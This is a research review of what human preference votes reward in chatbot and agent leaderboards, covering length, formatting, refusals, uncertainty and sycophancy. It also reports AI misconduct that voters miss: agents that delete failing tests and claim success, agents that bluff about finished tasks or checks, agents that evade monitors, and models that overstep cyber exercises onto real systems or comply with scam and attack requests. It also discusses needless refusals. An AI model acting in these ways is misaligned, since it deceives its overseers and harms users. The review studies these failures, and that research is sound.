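Findeis and colleagues mainly tested traits they had listed in advance, whereas Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used a program to find traits. They converted each answer in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes its input using only a few features at a time, reduced each difference to about four features out of 32. A language model named the features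 by reading examples, and a second one checked the names against new pairs. The researchers then estimated each feature's effect on winning, holding the difference in length fixed. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding.

On Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised the predicted chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Other preferences reversed between datasets. An informal tone helped on Arena but counted strongly against an answer in PRISM. Flippant jokes won votes on Arena and Reddit but lost them in HH-RLHF, a dataset widely used to train chatbots. A developer who mixes such datasets may therefore be training a model on contradictory preferences.

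Averages also hide disagreement between people. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 48 percentage points. Yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters preferred paragraphs.

In the same dataset, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability did 34 points worse. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The raters were apparently penalising answers that strayed from the question, rather than showing indifference to the environment.

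### Why studies disagree about length

Prolific concludes that length does not win votes. The most direct counterexample is Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a leaderboard built into a chat application. The application occasionally interrupts a conversation to show answers from two unnamed models, one of them the model the person was already using.

| Source | Platform | Measure of length | Result |
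|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Arena | Tokens, relative to both answers' total | Odds of winning 28% higher per standard deviation |
| Zilinskas and colleagues | compar:IA | Tokens | Odds 8% higher per standard deviation |
| Scale AI | SEAL Showdown | Tokens | An answer 2,000 tokens longer wins 67% of the time; one 2,000 tokens shorter wins 20% |
| Prolific | HUMAINE | Verbosity scored by a language model | Odds 4% lower per standard deviation |

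Part of the disagreement probably comes from different meanings of "length". Prolific reports that the wordier answer won in only about 15% of votes, yet verbosity had almost no effect on the odds of winning. Both can be true only if most pairs received equal verbosity scores, so the scores can't be simple word counts. A language model asked to rate verbosity may be rating padding, and voters could easily dislike padding while favouring longer answers that cover more. HUMAINE's participants praised some models for thoroughness and complained about walls of text from the same models, which fits this interpretation.

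The estimated effect of length also depends on which other features the formula includes. SEAL Showdown's 67% and 20% are raw figures, so they include the advantage of any strong model that happens to write long answers. The compar:IA estimate of 8% may be too low, because its formula also includes the ratio of distinct words to total words, which falls as an answer gets longer. That ratio had a strongly negative effect, so it probably absorbed some of the benefit of length.

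Extra length also seems to help less when answers are already long. On compar:IA, an extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones. The typical answer there had 691 tokens, far more than in Arena's early data. As models write longer answers, the measured preference for length could weaken even if the voters and their tastes stay the same.

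The voters and interfaces differ as well. HUMAINE's participants have to read several rounds of answers, so they may tire of long text sooner than Arena's visitors, who usually vote after one. SEAL Showdown's users are mostly graduates, with a median age of 31, and watch both answers appear as the models write them. Scale AI found that these users favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because a delay suggests careful thought. When Scale AI adjusted its ranking for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering fell from 2nd to 7th.

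No study has yet separated these explanations. Applying the same measure of length and the same adjustments to the votes from all four platforms would be a useful start. Any remaining differences would have to come from the voters, the interface, the prompts, or the models.

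## Do voters mark down refusals, doubt and disagreement?

Studies that examined refusals separately found that voters mark them down heavily and disclaimers more mildly, although refusals made up only about 6% of the answers in one early set of Arena votes. In experiments on personal advice, people preferred a chatbot that took their side.

Voters might mark down a cautious answer for at least three reasons: they can't check the facts, they value comfort over accuracy, or the answer really is less useful. In the third case, they are right to mark it down.

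### Refusals on Arena

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 Arena votes on conversations with a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, using categories including ethical refusal, technical refusal and disclaimer, and trained a classifier to label the rest. In an ethical refusal, the chatbot cites harm, law or morality, as when it declines to explain how to hack a computer. In a technical refusal, it cites a limitation, such as having no access to today's gold price. In a disclaimer, it mentions one of these concerns but still attempts the task. The classifier agreed with the hand labels on 88% of test answers.

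In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) then had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs of answers.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Voters: wins in all votes | Voters: wins without ties | GPT-4o: wins without ties | Llama 3 70B: wins without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 53% | 50% | 50% |
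| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 43% | 47% | 45% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 14% | 38% | 32% |

Voters called far more ties than the two models did, so the columns without ties give the fairer comparison. Voters and models rated technical refusals similarly, but the models rated ethical refusals much more favourably. Pasch suggests that safety training taught the models to treat such refusals as good behaviour, but didn't test this explanation or judge whether the voters or the models were right. A developer who replaced voters with model judges would still reward ethical refusals more than voters do.

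The table includes some votes between two refusals. Ethical refusals won 4% of votes against a normal answer, and technical refusals won 13%. After adjusting for the models and the length of their answers, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32. A technical refusal lowered the chance of winning by an estimated 21 points.

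If a tie counts as half a win, each ethical refusal loses a model about 0.35 of a win. A model that refused 2.7% of prompts on ethical grounds would therefore score about 6 points lower on Arena's scale than an otherwise identical model that never did, and one that refused 10% would score about 24 points lower.

Refusals may affect votes enough to change which models compete with each other. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, fitted a model of users' choices to Arena votes and found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete on risky prompts. Requiring every model to follow the same refusal policy could remove this advantage and strengthen the proprietary models' position.

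### When a refusal deserves to lose

Many of the refusals in Arena's data were probably needless. Pasch ran the prompts that had led to ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for content such as violence and illegal activity, and it left 70% of them unflagged. Many of these were requests for light-hearted jokes or ways to cheat in a video game. A voter who wants a harmless joke and gets a refusal is right to prefer the other answer. But the tool can miss harmful requests, so 70% is only a rough estimate of how many refusals were unnecessary.

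Voters were slightly more tolerant when the tool flagged the prompt. Ethical refusals won 11% of those votes, compared with 7% for unflagged prompts. For prompts about illegal activity, they won 15%, lost 34% and tied 51%. There were probably so many ties partly because both models often refused. Voters who picked a winner still chose the other answer more than twice as often as the refusal.

The people who cast these votes had also made the requests. Someone who asks for help with a scam may accurately judge which answer is more useful, but the scam's victim has no vote. A refusal can therefore be the right answer even when it is less useful to the voter.

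Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to imagine having either a harmless or a harmful reason for making the same request. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. Each participant rated eight answers. Participants with either motive preferred full compliance, and the motive had almost no effect on their ratings. But they were playing a role, so the result is weak evidence about people who really intend harm.

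All four types of refusal received lower ratings than full compliance, and a flat refusal was rated lowest. Explaining the refusal or redirecting the user to a safer topic helped somewhat. Zheng and colleagues found that people preferred partial compliance, which gives general information without details that someone could act on, to the other three types. It lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

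One problem with partial compliance is that people may like it partly because they don't notice the refusal. Zheng and colleagues define it as a deliberately vague answer, with no statement that the model is declining anything. The study didn't test an answer with the same general information plus an open statement that something was left out, so it can't show how much of the benefit depends on concealment.

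Zheng and colleagues also tested five reward models, along with GPT-4o as a judge. Participants preferred partial compliance, but these models often gave it their lowest scores, and several scored a flat refusal highest when the user's motive was harmful. Training with these reward models would therefore not simply reproduce what users like.

### What people do after a refusal

Voters see a refusal beside another answer, but most chatbot users see only one answer. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measured how refusals affect whether such users continue the conversation. Simply comparing conversations with and without refusals would be misleading because refusals are concentrated among risky prompts, and users who send those prompts tend to leave sooner anyway.

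Kireyev instead used the randomness in how chatbots generate text, which can make a chatbot refuse a prompt once and answer it another time. In one case, two people sent the chatbot Vicuna-13b an identical request for a violent gangster speech. It refused one, who left, and answered the other, who continued. Kireyev compared many near-identical prompts in this way. A second method used all the risky conversations and adjusted for each prompt's meaning and risk score. The two methods assume that nothing else about the conversation affects both whether the chatbot refuses and whether the user continues.

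The data covered 15 models in two public collections of conversations. Kireyev analysed each model separately in each collection, which gave 13 sufficiently precise estimates. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. For three successive versions of GPT-4, from March 2023 to January 2024, the reduction shrank from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points. For the chatbot Koala-13b, the unadjusted comparison gave a drop of 21 points, but the adjusted estimate was 3 points and could have been due to chance.

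Continuing a conversation isn't always a sign of satisfaction. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the original request. And someone who gets a complete answer may leave because they need nothing more. Both patterns could make the penalty for refusing look smaller than it is. Kireyev's results still suggest that the penalty varies greatly with the model and its users, whereas Arena's data give one average for a crowd that includes many people testing the models.

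### Does doubt lose votes?

Voters mark down disclaimers much less than refusals. In Pasch's data, answers with a technical disclaimer won 25% of votes against normal answers, and those with an ethical disclaimer won 27%. After adjustment, technical disclaimers lowered the chance of winning by about 10 points and ethical ones by about 7. Many of these disclaimers are stock phrases about being an AI, so the figures don't show how voters treat a specific and justified doubt. HUMAINE's measure of calibration is closer to a test of this, and answers whose confidence fitted the evidence were also slightly more likely to lose.

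The main early experiment on confidence is in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers first had one group of people score 900 texts for overall quality and another mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other error, and factual errors lowered it much less.

They then generated 1,500 texts, using hidden instructions to make some sound authoritative and others uncertain. Separate groups of raters judged quality, errors and assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The raters missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive texts.

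The researchers found fewer factual errors in the uncertain texts than in texts written without special instructions, but the raters reported more. Hosking and colleagues note that the uncertain texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false. The raters apparently treated an uncertain tone as a sign of error.

Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher scores. The instruction to express uncertainty also told models to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic. One model replied that it didn't know much about making sloe gin and offered to explain ordinary gin instead. Raters could reasonably mark that answer down for not addressing the question. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is more convincing because it concerns errors that raters missed rather than their preferences.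 But the researchers knew their own hypothesis, so independent experts would have been a better standard.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared refusals, the most extreme form of doubt, with wrong answers. They asked 599 Americans to rate their satisfaction, from 1 to 5, with prepared replies to 18 general-knowledge questions. Some replies were correct, some were deliberately false, and in four of the five groups some were refusals. The reported differences imply averages of about 3.8 for correct answers and 3.0 for false ones. Refusals averaged between 1.2 and 1.9, depending on the group.

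Participants also rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people can prefer a definite answer to a refusal even when they recognise that the answer is less accurate. They may be right, but the averages don't establish it. Participants gave the false answers an average accuracy rating of about 3.1 out of 5, just above the middle of the scale, so many of them probably believed those answers. A better test would use only the answers that a participant rated as inaccurate, and check whether that participant still found them more satisfying than refusals.

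Every question also had a known answer, so a refusal was less useful than a correct reply. Participants had nothing to lose by believing a false reply. Someone who had to act on the answer, such as a patient choosing a dose, might have rated the refusals differently.

Giving a reason for a refusal, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when the system refused two of the 18 questions. When it refused four, the increase was small and could have been due to chance. Refusals did not lead participants to rate the system's other answers as more accurate.

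Yet the refusals had no clear effect on participants' rating of the system as a whole. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher. They were also worse than others at telling correct answers from false ones. A vote on a single answer may therefore exaggerate how much an occasional refusal matters to most people who use the same chatbot for longer.

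### Taking the user's side

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises research that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. Across 11 language models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Three randomised experiments with 2,405 participants tested how this validation affects people in conflict with someone else. Those who received validating advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to accept responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted the validating chatbot more and preferred it.

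*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the research, gives detailed results for an experiment in which participants chatted live with a chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were with the validating chatbot. The estimates adjust for participants' demographics, personality and attitudes to AI.

| What participants rated | Difference in points | 95% interval |
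|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +1.06 | 0.81 to 1.30 |
| Likelihood of repairing the conflict | −0.51 | −0.78 to −0.25 |
| Quality of the responses | +0.38 | 0.20 to 0.56 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.51 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| Trust in the chatbot's performance | +0.30 | 0.14 to 0.47 |
| Moral trust in the chatbot | +0.31 | 0.12 to 0.51 |

Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the two groups should have been equally in the right on average. The difference in how right they felt was therefore caused by the chatbot's manner, not the merits of their conflicts. The experiment can't show which group judged itself more accurately, because personal conflicts have no established correct answer to compare against. A chatbot that criticised everyone would also distort people's judgement, but the comparison with human advice suggests that current chatbots err towards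 too much validation.

Participants rated the chatbot they had used instead of choosing between two answers side by side. A direct comparison could make flattery more obvious and so less attractive, or make criticism feel harsher. Votes suggest that some preference for agreement remains when people compare answers. Wu and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues in which answers that matched a user's stated view often received higher preference ratings. In HUMAINE, more sycophantic answers were also slightly more likely to win, even after adjusting for each model's strength.

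### Telling the explanations apart

Two changes to an ordinary voting study would help separate the three explanations. Researchers could tell voters which claims are false before they choose, and could show them two answers that contain the same information and differ only in how confident they sound.

| Explanation | If voters know which claims are false | If only the confidence differs |
|---|---|---|
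| Voters can't check the facts | Cautious answers stop losing to false ones | The confident wording wins because it seems more accurate |
| Voters value comfort over accuracy | Cautious answers keep losing to false ones | The confident wording wins because it is more reassuring |
| The cautious answer is less useful | Cautious answers lose only to true ones | Neither wording has an advantage |

No study described here combines the two changes. Hosking and colleagues provide the best evidence that people overlook errors in confident writing, but their instructions changed the texts' content as well as their tone. Separate ratings of accuracy and satisfaction, as in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, can show when people prefer answers they know are wrong, if researchers analyse each person's ratings together.

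The refusal studies fit the third explanation best. Most of the refused prompts on Arena appear to have been harmless, and a refusal gives the user little useful information. Participants may have preferred validation because it comforted them, but they may also have been unable to check the advice, since they knew only their own version of the conflict. A study could test this by giving some participants the other person's version before they rate the chatbot. If they still preferred validation, ignorance of the other side would be a less likely reason.

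Unlike ordinary votes, Cheng and colleagues' experiments also measured how the advice affected participants. Their willingness to repair a conflict fell, which is a reason to think that a preference for validation isn't harmless, although the experiment measured intentions and not what participants later did.

### When voters reward accuracy and sources

Voters don't always favour the answer that sounds surest or kindest. In all five groups that Nahar and colleagues studied, participants were more satisfied with correct answers than with false ones. The questions came from TruthfulQA, so some of the correct answers probably contradicted misconceptions that participants held. The clinicians who compared answers to medical questions usually preferred the one they considered less harmful.

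A model can get high ratings without sounding assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than Llama 2 13B at the same rated quality. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky in which readers preferred less human-like text in many settings.

People also reward sources. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 24,000 paired conversations with models that can search the web, and about 12,000 votes on them. The number of citations in an answer influenced the votes, which suggests that people want evidence for what they read. Voters also seemed to value the search itself, since models that relied only on their training did significantly worse on questions that called for search.

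Citations influenced votes even when the cited page did not directly support the claim. Voters could often have discovered this by opening the link, so they may have lacked time or interest more than expertise. The platform could test this by marking citations that don't support the claim before people vote. If those citations stopped winning votes, it would suggest that voters care whether a citation supports the claim but rarely check.

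## Which safety-relevant behaviour can a voter not see?

A voter who doubts a citation can open the link, but even a careful voter can't detect some other failures. Some are too rare to turn up in one comparison, and some appear only late in a long session or when the model has tools to misuse. If a model hides a failure well, the voter will mistake it for a success. These limits may partly explain HUMAINE's many ties on trust and safety.

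These failures matter most for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by running programs, editing files and searching the web.

### What a pair of answers leaves out

Arena's chat voters usually decide after a turn or two, so they can miss faults that only appear in longer sessions. On Agent Arena, its platform for agents, Arena counted an average of about 16.5 tool calls per session in one week. Arena uses the term "bluster" for agents that object to a user's instruction in firm terms but give way under further pressure, and someone who votes after the first reply would see only the objection.

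Other faults appear only when a model can use tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a rough 95% interval of 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Chat votes could not have revealed this behaviour, because a chatbot without tools cannot act on anyone else's computer.

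Concealment is an even harder problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a set of software tests. It failed to convert one test, deleted it, and then announced "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick, although its reasoning mentioned the deletion. A voter would probably prefer this report to one from another agent that admitted a test was missing, and collecting more votes would only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong result.

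### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose model A fails in 1% of its answers and model B in 2%, and they are otherwise equally good. Suppose also that voters notice every failure, always vote against it and never call a tie. Only B fails in 1.98% of contests and only A fails in 0.98%. The other 97.04% split evenly, so A's share of wins is

0.0198 + 0.5 × 0.9704 = 0.505

This puts A only about 3.5 points ahead on Arena's scale, although B fails twice as often. According to LMSYS's 2024 estimate of the effect of length, B could close that gap by writing answers less than a tenth of a standard deviation longer.

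To have an 80% chance of detecting A's lead at the usual 95% confidence level, a study would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (0.505 − 0.5)² ≈ 78,000

votes between these two models. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 95% and the 80%, and 0.25 is the variance of an even choice between two options. If the models met only shared opponents and never each other, each would need about 157,000 votes. In the Arena data that Jung and colleagues analysed, the average model had about 5,100.

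The assumption that voters notice every failure is optimistic. If they noticed one in ten, the visible failure rates would be 0.1% and 0.2%, and the study would need about 7.8 million votes between A and B.

Counting failures directly takes much less data than inferring them from votes, because something other than a failure decides almost every vote and adds noise. With perfect checking, about 2,300 sessions per model would be enough to tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% would take about 23,500 sessions per model, even with perfect checking.

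Some serious failures are far rarer than that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. These counts don't give a failure rate, because most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access. But the first search shows that even people looking for a rare failure can miss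 one.

Votes also don't record how bad a failure is, so a model loses one comparison whether it deletes a customer's database or writes a dull birthday toast.

### Agent Arena

In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for agents that does not use pairwise votes. People bring their own work to the site, and Arena assigns a model at random and records what happens. In one week they set 160,480 tasks; 17.5% involved writing code and 10.8% involved research. The first version of the leaderboard combined five signals, which Arena defines as follows.

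| Signal | What Arena records | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove" | User |
| Praise versus complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more explicit praise than complaint | User |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | User |
| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needs after causing an error in Bash, a program that runs typed commands | Computer |
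| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that does not exist | Computer |

For each signal, Arena estimates how much a model changes the outcome compared with a baseline, usually an equal mix of all the models:

effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome with the baseline mix

If three models succeed on 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks, the baseline is 60% and their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. Arena averages the effects across the signals and gives recent sessions more weight.

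Arena can call these effects causal because it assigns models at random. If users chose their own models, those with the hardest tasks might pick the strongest model and lower its success rate. On 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) estimated effects of +12.19% for Claude Opus 5 and +10.86% for GPT 5.6 Sol, using data from 1.79 million sessions and 49 models.

Agent Arena still relies heavily on what users notice. Three of the five original signals come from the user, and they make up 60% of a plain average. An agent that hides a failure can therefore earn approval and praise. Arena found in its own data that agents sometimes leave part of a multi-part request unfinished and present the whole as complete. It calls this "bluffing" and considers it rarer but more consequential than openly leaving a part unfinished. None of the five signals measured bluffing directly.

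Arena revised the signals and their definitions on 18 November 2026 and introduced an Agent Arena Index. Its Coding Index of 22 November lists four signals, one of which is still praise versus complaint.

### The Alignment Index

The Arena Alignment Index, published on 8 October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions in an attempt to measure some of what users miss. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the three kinds of behaviour the index covers.

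An unauthorised action is something an agent does that the user didn't ask for. If someone asks an agent to tidy a folder's file names and it also deletes duplicate files, the deletion is unauthorised even if it was sensible. False attribution means crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source, such as presenting a blogger's opinion as a court's ruling. Deceptive completion is a false claim to have finished the task. A user may discover an unauthorised deletion when they notice a file is missing, but if they believe a false claim of completion, they have no reason to check.

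Arena reports that newer generations of models score better. Even so, leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks that they never ran. The index averages about 3,300 sessions per model. By the calculation above, that is enough to tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate if every label is correct, but far too few to tell 0.1% from 0.2%.

The order of models on this index seems to differ from their order on the Coding Index.

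| Model | Alignment Index, October 2026 | Coding Index, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Among the highest scores | 13th |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6th | 2nd |
| Grok 4.7 | Among the highest scores | Not in the top 15 |

Arena names GPT-6.1 Sol first among its high scorers, and IT之家 reports that several OpenAI models were near the top, so GPT-6.1 Sol probably ranked above Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 is well ahead on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), with 1,380 points to 1,241. The index ranks each model at its best setting.

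This is very weak evidence that users prefer less aligned models. Two unrelated rankings will put any given pair of models in opposite orders half the time. Among four models, a perfect match or a perfect reversal would happen by chance one time in 12, and among five, one time in 60. The Coding Index is also a poor substitute for a chat leaderboard, since it combines praise with task completion and other signals, came out six weeks later, and includes newer models. Comparing all 27 models with their chat scores would be more informative, but it would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation were about 0.5 or stronger.

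### Dangerous requests

Few ordinary sessions contain a request that an agent should refuse, so Arena built a separate test for such requests. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), another Chinese news report, describes the agent safety ranking that Arena released on 3 December 2026. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, including requests for help with cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), for a total of 55,125 runs. The agents worked in a sandbox with no connection to the internet or real accounts, and other models judged whether the agents had helped.

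| Model | Complied, share of all runs | Complied at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 3.6% | not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 8.4% | not given |
| M3.1 Flash (MiniMax) | 44.2% | 68.3% |
| Average of the 15 models | about 15% | 28.8% |

The test behind the last column involved repeated runs, and nobody followed up on a refusal, so 凤凰网科技 goes too far in reading it as a sign that models' defences weaken when someone keeps asking. More runs give a model more chances to comply even if its behaviour never changes. If M3.1 Flash had the same 44.2% chance of complying with every request, and the runs were independent, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of the requests. The actual figure was 68.3%, which suggests that it reliably refuses some requests and nearly always carries out others. For an attacker, the 68.3% is still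 the more relevant number, since trying again takes little effort.

The ranking also shows that the text of a refusal can mislead. In 29.5% of cases, the model used a tool before refusing, and a chat voter would have seen only the refusal. The first tool call may have been harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, so 29.5% is not a rate of harm.

Models complied in 26.9% of runs that opened with a tool call and 2.1% of runs that opened with text. Together with the 15% average, these figures imply that about half of all runs opened with a tool call. Many of the runs that opened with text were probably immediate refusals, so opening with text may be a result of refusing rather than a cause of it. A developer could test whether making an agent write before it acts makes it safer by requiring a written first step and running the same requests again.

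Models complied more often with scam requests (18.9%) than with cyberattack requests (11.6%). A scam may need only persuasive writing, which is harder to distinguish from legitimate work.

All 735 requests deserved a refusal, so a model that refused everything would rank first. Models can also refuse too much, which is why chat voters are often right to mark down refusals and why this ranking needs a companion test of harmless requests. Arena calls this version a preview. It includes no closed commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena plans to test next by the same method.

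### Coding agents outside Arena

Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, has separately studied agents in real use. Zhang examined 8,600 coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. Zhang used a language model to check each session for overselling, where the agent gives the user a better picture of its work than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, where the agent weakens a test or review process without permission.

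The study counted a case as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives these rates of severe cases:

| Sessions | Overselling | Monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% of 4,788 | 1.9% of 4,990 |
| Transluce's own | 0.1% of 3,627 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The SWE-chat rates are close to the 1% and 2% used in the earlier calculation, so even a model with half the usual rate would gain only a few points in a vote. Counting milder cases would increase the totals.

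By contrast, the same procedure found almost no severe cases in Transluce's sessions, perhaps because its staff use different models, set different tasks or supervise their agents more closely. An agent's failure rate in one workplace is therefore a poor guide to its rate in another. These rates also can't reliably rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Agent Arena avoids this problem by assigning models at random.

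### Who labels the failures?

People cannot read tens of thousands of long sessions, so studies of this size depend on language models to label them. When failures are rare, a small error rate in the labels can distort the results badly. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures but also flags 2% of good sessions by mistake:

| Model | Real failure rate | Good sessions wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
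|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% | 2.9% |
| B | 2% | 2% | 3.8% |
| B, with a more lenient judge | 2% | 1% | 2.8% |

If the same judge scores both A and B, the order is right, but B no longer looks twice as bad as A, and about half of B's flagged sessions are false alarms. If the judge is slightly more lenient towards B, the order reverses.

AI judges could plausibly be too lenient with their own responses. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. That result concerns which answer is better, and a judge might be fairer when it checks a fact, such as whether a file was deleted. But a claim such as "all tests pass" can be a lie, a mistake or a loose summary, and a judge could favour its own response when deciding which it is.

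Zhang's study had some protection against this. Claude Opus 5 was the judge, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, then produced counterarguments to every severe finding. The researchers read samples and rewrote the instructions where the two disagreed. This second check can remove false alarms but cannot recover failures the judge missed. To estimate how many the judge missed, people would have to read a random sample of the sessions it passed.

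Commercial interest is another reason to want outside checks. Arena sells to some of the laboratories it ranks, and it announced the Alignment Index on the same day as its $200 million funding round. According to IT之家, Arena argued in the funding announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to test whether AI is safe in real use, and that it was starting to take on that role. The published results show no sign that Arena favours its customers. A likelier problem is that a laboratory could use purchased analysis to learn what the index detects, then train its models to avoid those faults without making them more honest in general. Transluce also has an interest, since it develops software for analysing agents' transcripts and benefits if people believe that agents need monitoring.

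## How does training on preferences change a model's persona?

A model's persona is the stable character it presents across conversations. Training on human votes can change it, in theory by turning a slight preference among voters into a strong habit in the model. Experiments also show that models give less varied answers after training. But developers usually start with supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate sample answers, and this stage often reduces variety as much as training on votes does, or more. Few experiments isolate the effect of the votes.

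### From votes to a new model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Preference training changes them. The developer first fits a reward model to the votes, so that the difference between two answers' rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that a voter prefers the first to the second. The developer then adjusts the language model to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities.

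Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give only the highest-scoring answer, even if it owed its score to an error in the reward model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write the quantity that the developer maximises as

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ stands for the original model's probabilities and π for the new ones. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the new model gives. The number β sets the price of moving away. For any one prompt, the best possible probabilities are

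π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To find the new probabilities, multiply each answer's original probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total so that they add up to 1.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

In HUMAINE's data, an answer one standard deviation more flattering than its rival had 1.12 times the odds of winning, after adjustment for each model's strength. The matching reward gap is ln 1.12, or 0.113. Suppose the original model gives a flattering answer and a plain one equally often, and the two are otherwise equally good. Let p be the new probability of the flattering answer. Raising p increases the average reward at a rate of 0.113 and the penalty at a rate of β × ln(p/(1 − p)), so the best value of p is where the two rates are equal. If β is 0.1, a common setting, this happens when

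p/(1 − p) = e^(0.113/0.1) = 3.1

The model now gives the flattering answer about three times as often as the plain one, although voters barely preferred it. HUMAINE's pooled odds ratio of 1.33 becomes about 17 to 1. In general, training raises the voters' odds to the power 1/β:

| Voters' odds | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 to 1 | 1.12 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
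| 1.33 to 1 | 1.33 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| 1.5 to 1 (60% against 40%) | 1.5 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 4 to 1 (80% against 20%) | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | about a million to 1 |

When β is 1, the model flatters in the same proportion as voters chose flattery. Any lower value exaggerates their preference.

These figures assume that the reward model reproduces the voters' odds exactly, that training reaches the theoretical optimum, and that no other reward counts against flattery. Developers often stop training early and add other rewards, so the real effect could be much smaller. It could also be larger, for example if two answers differ by more than one standard deviation. Doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β, so a β of 0.1 can have different effects in laboratories that scale their rewards differently.

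The result also depends on how the model behaved before preference training. If it flattered users in 1 of 100 answers, multiplying the odds by 3.1 would raise this to 3 in 100, and multiplying them by 17 would raise it to 15. Preference training strengthens habits a model already has, so earlier training limits how much votes can change its persona.

### Why variety shrinks

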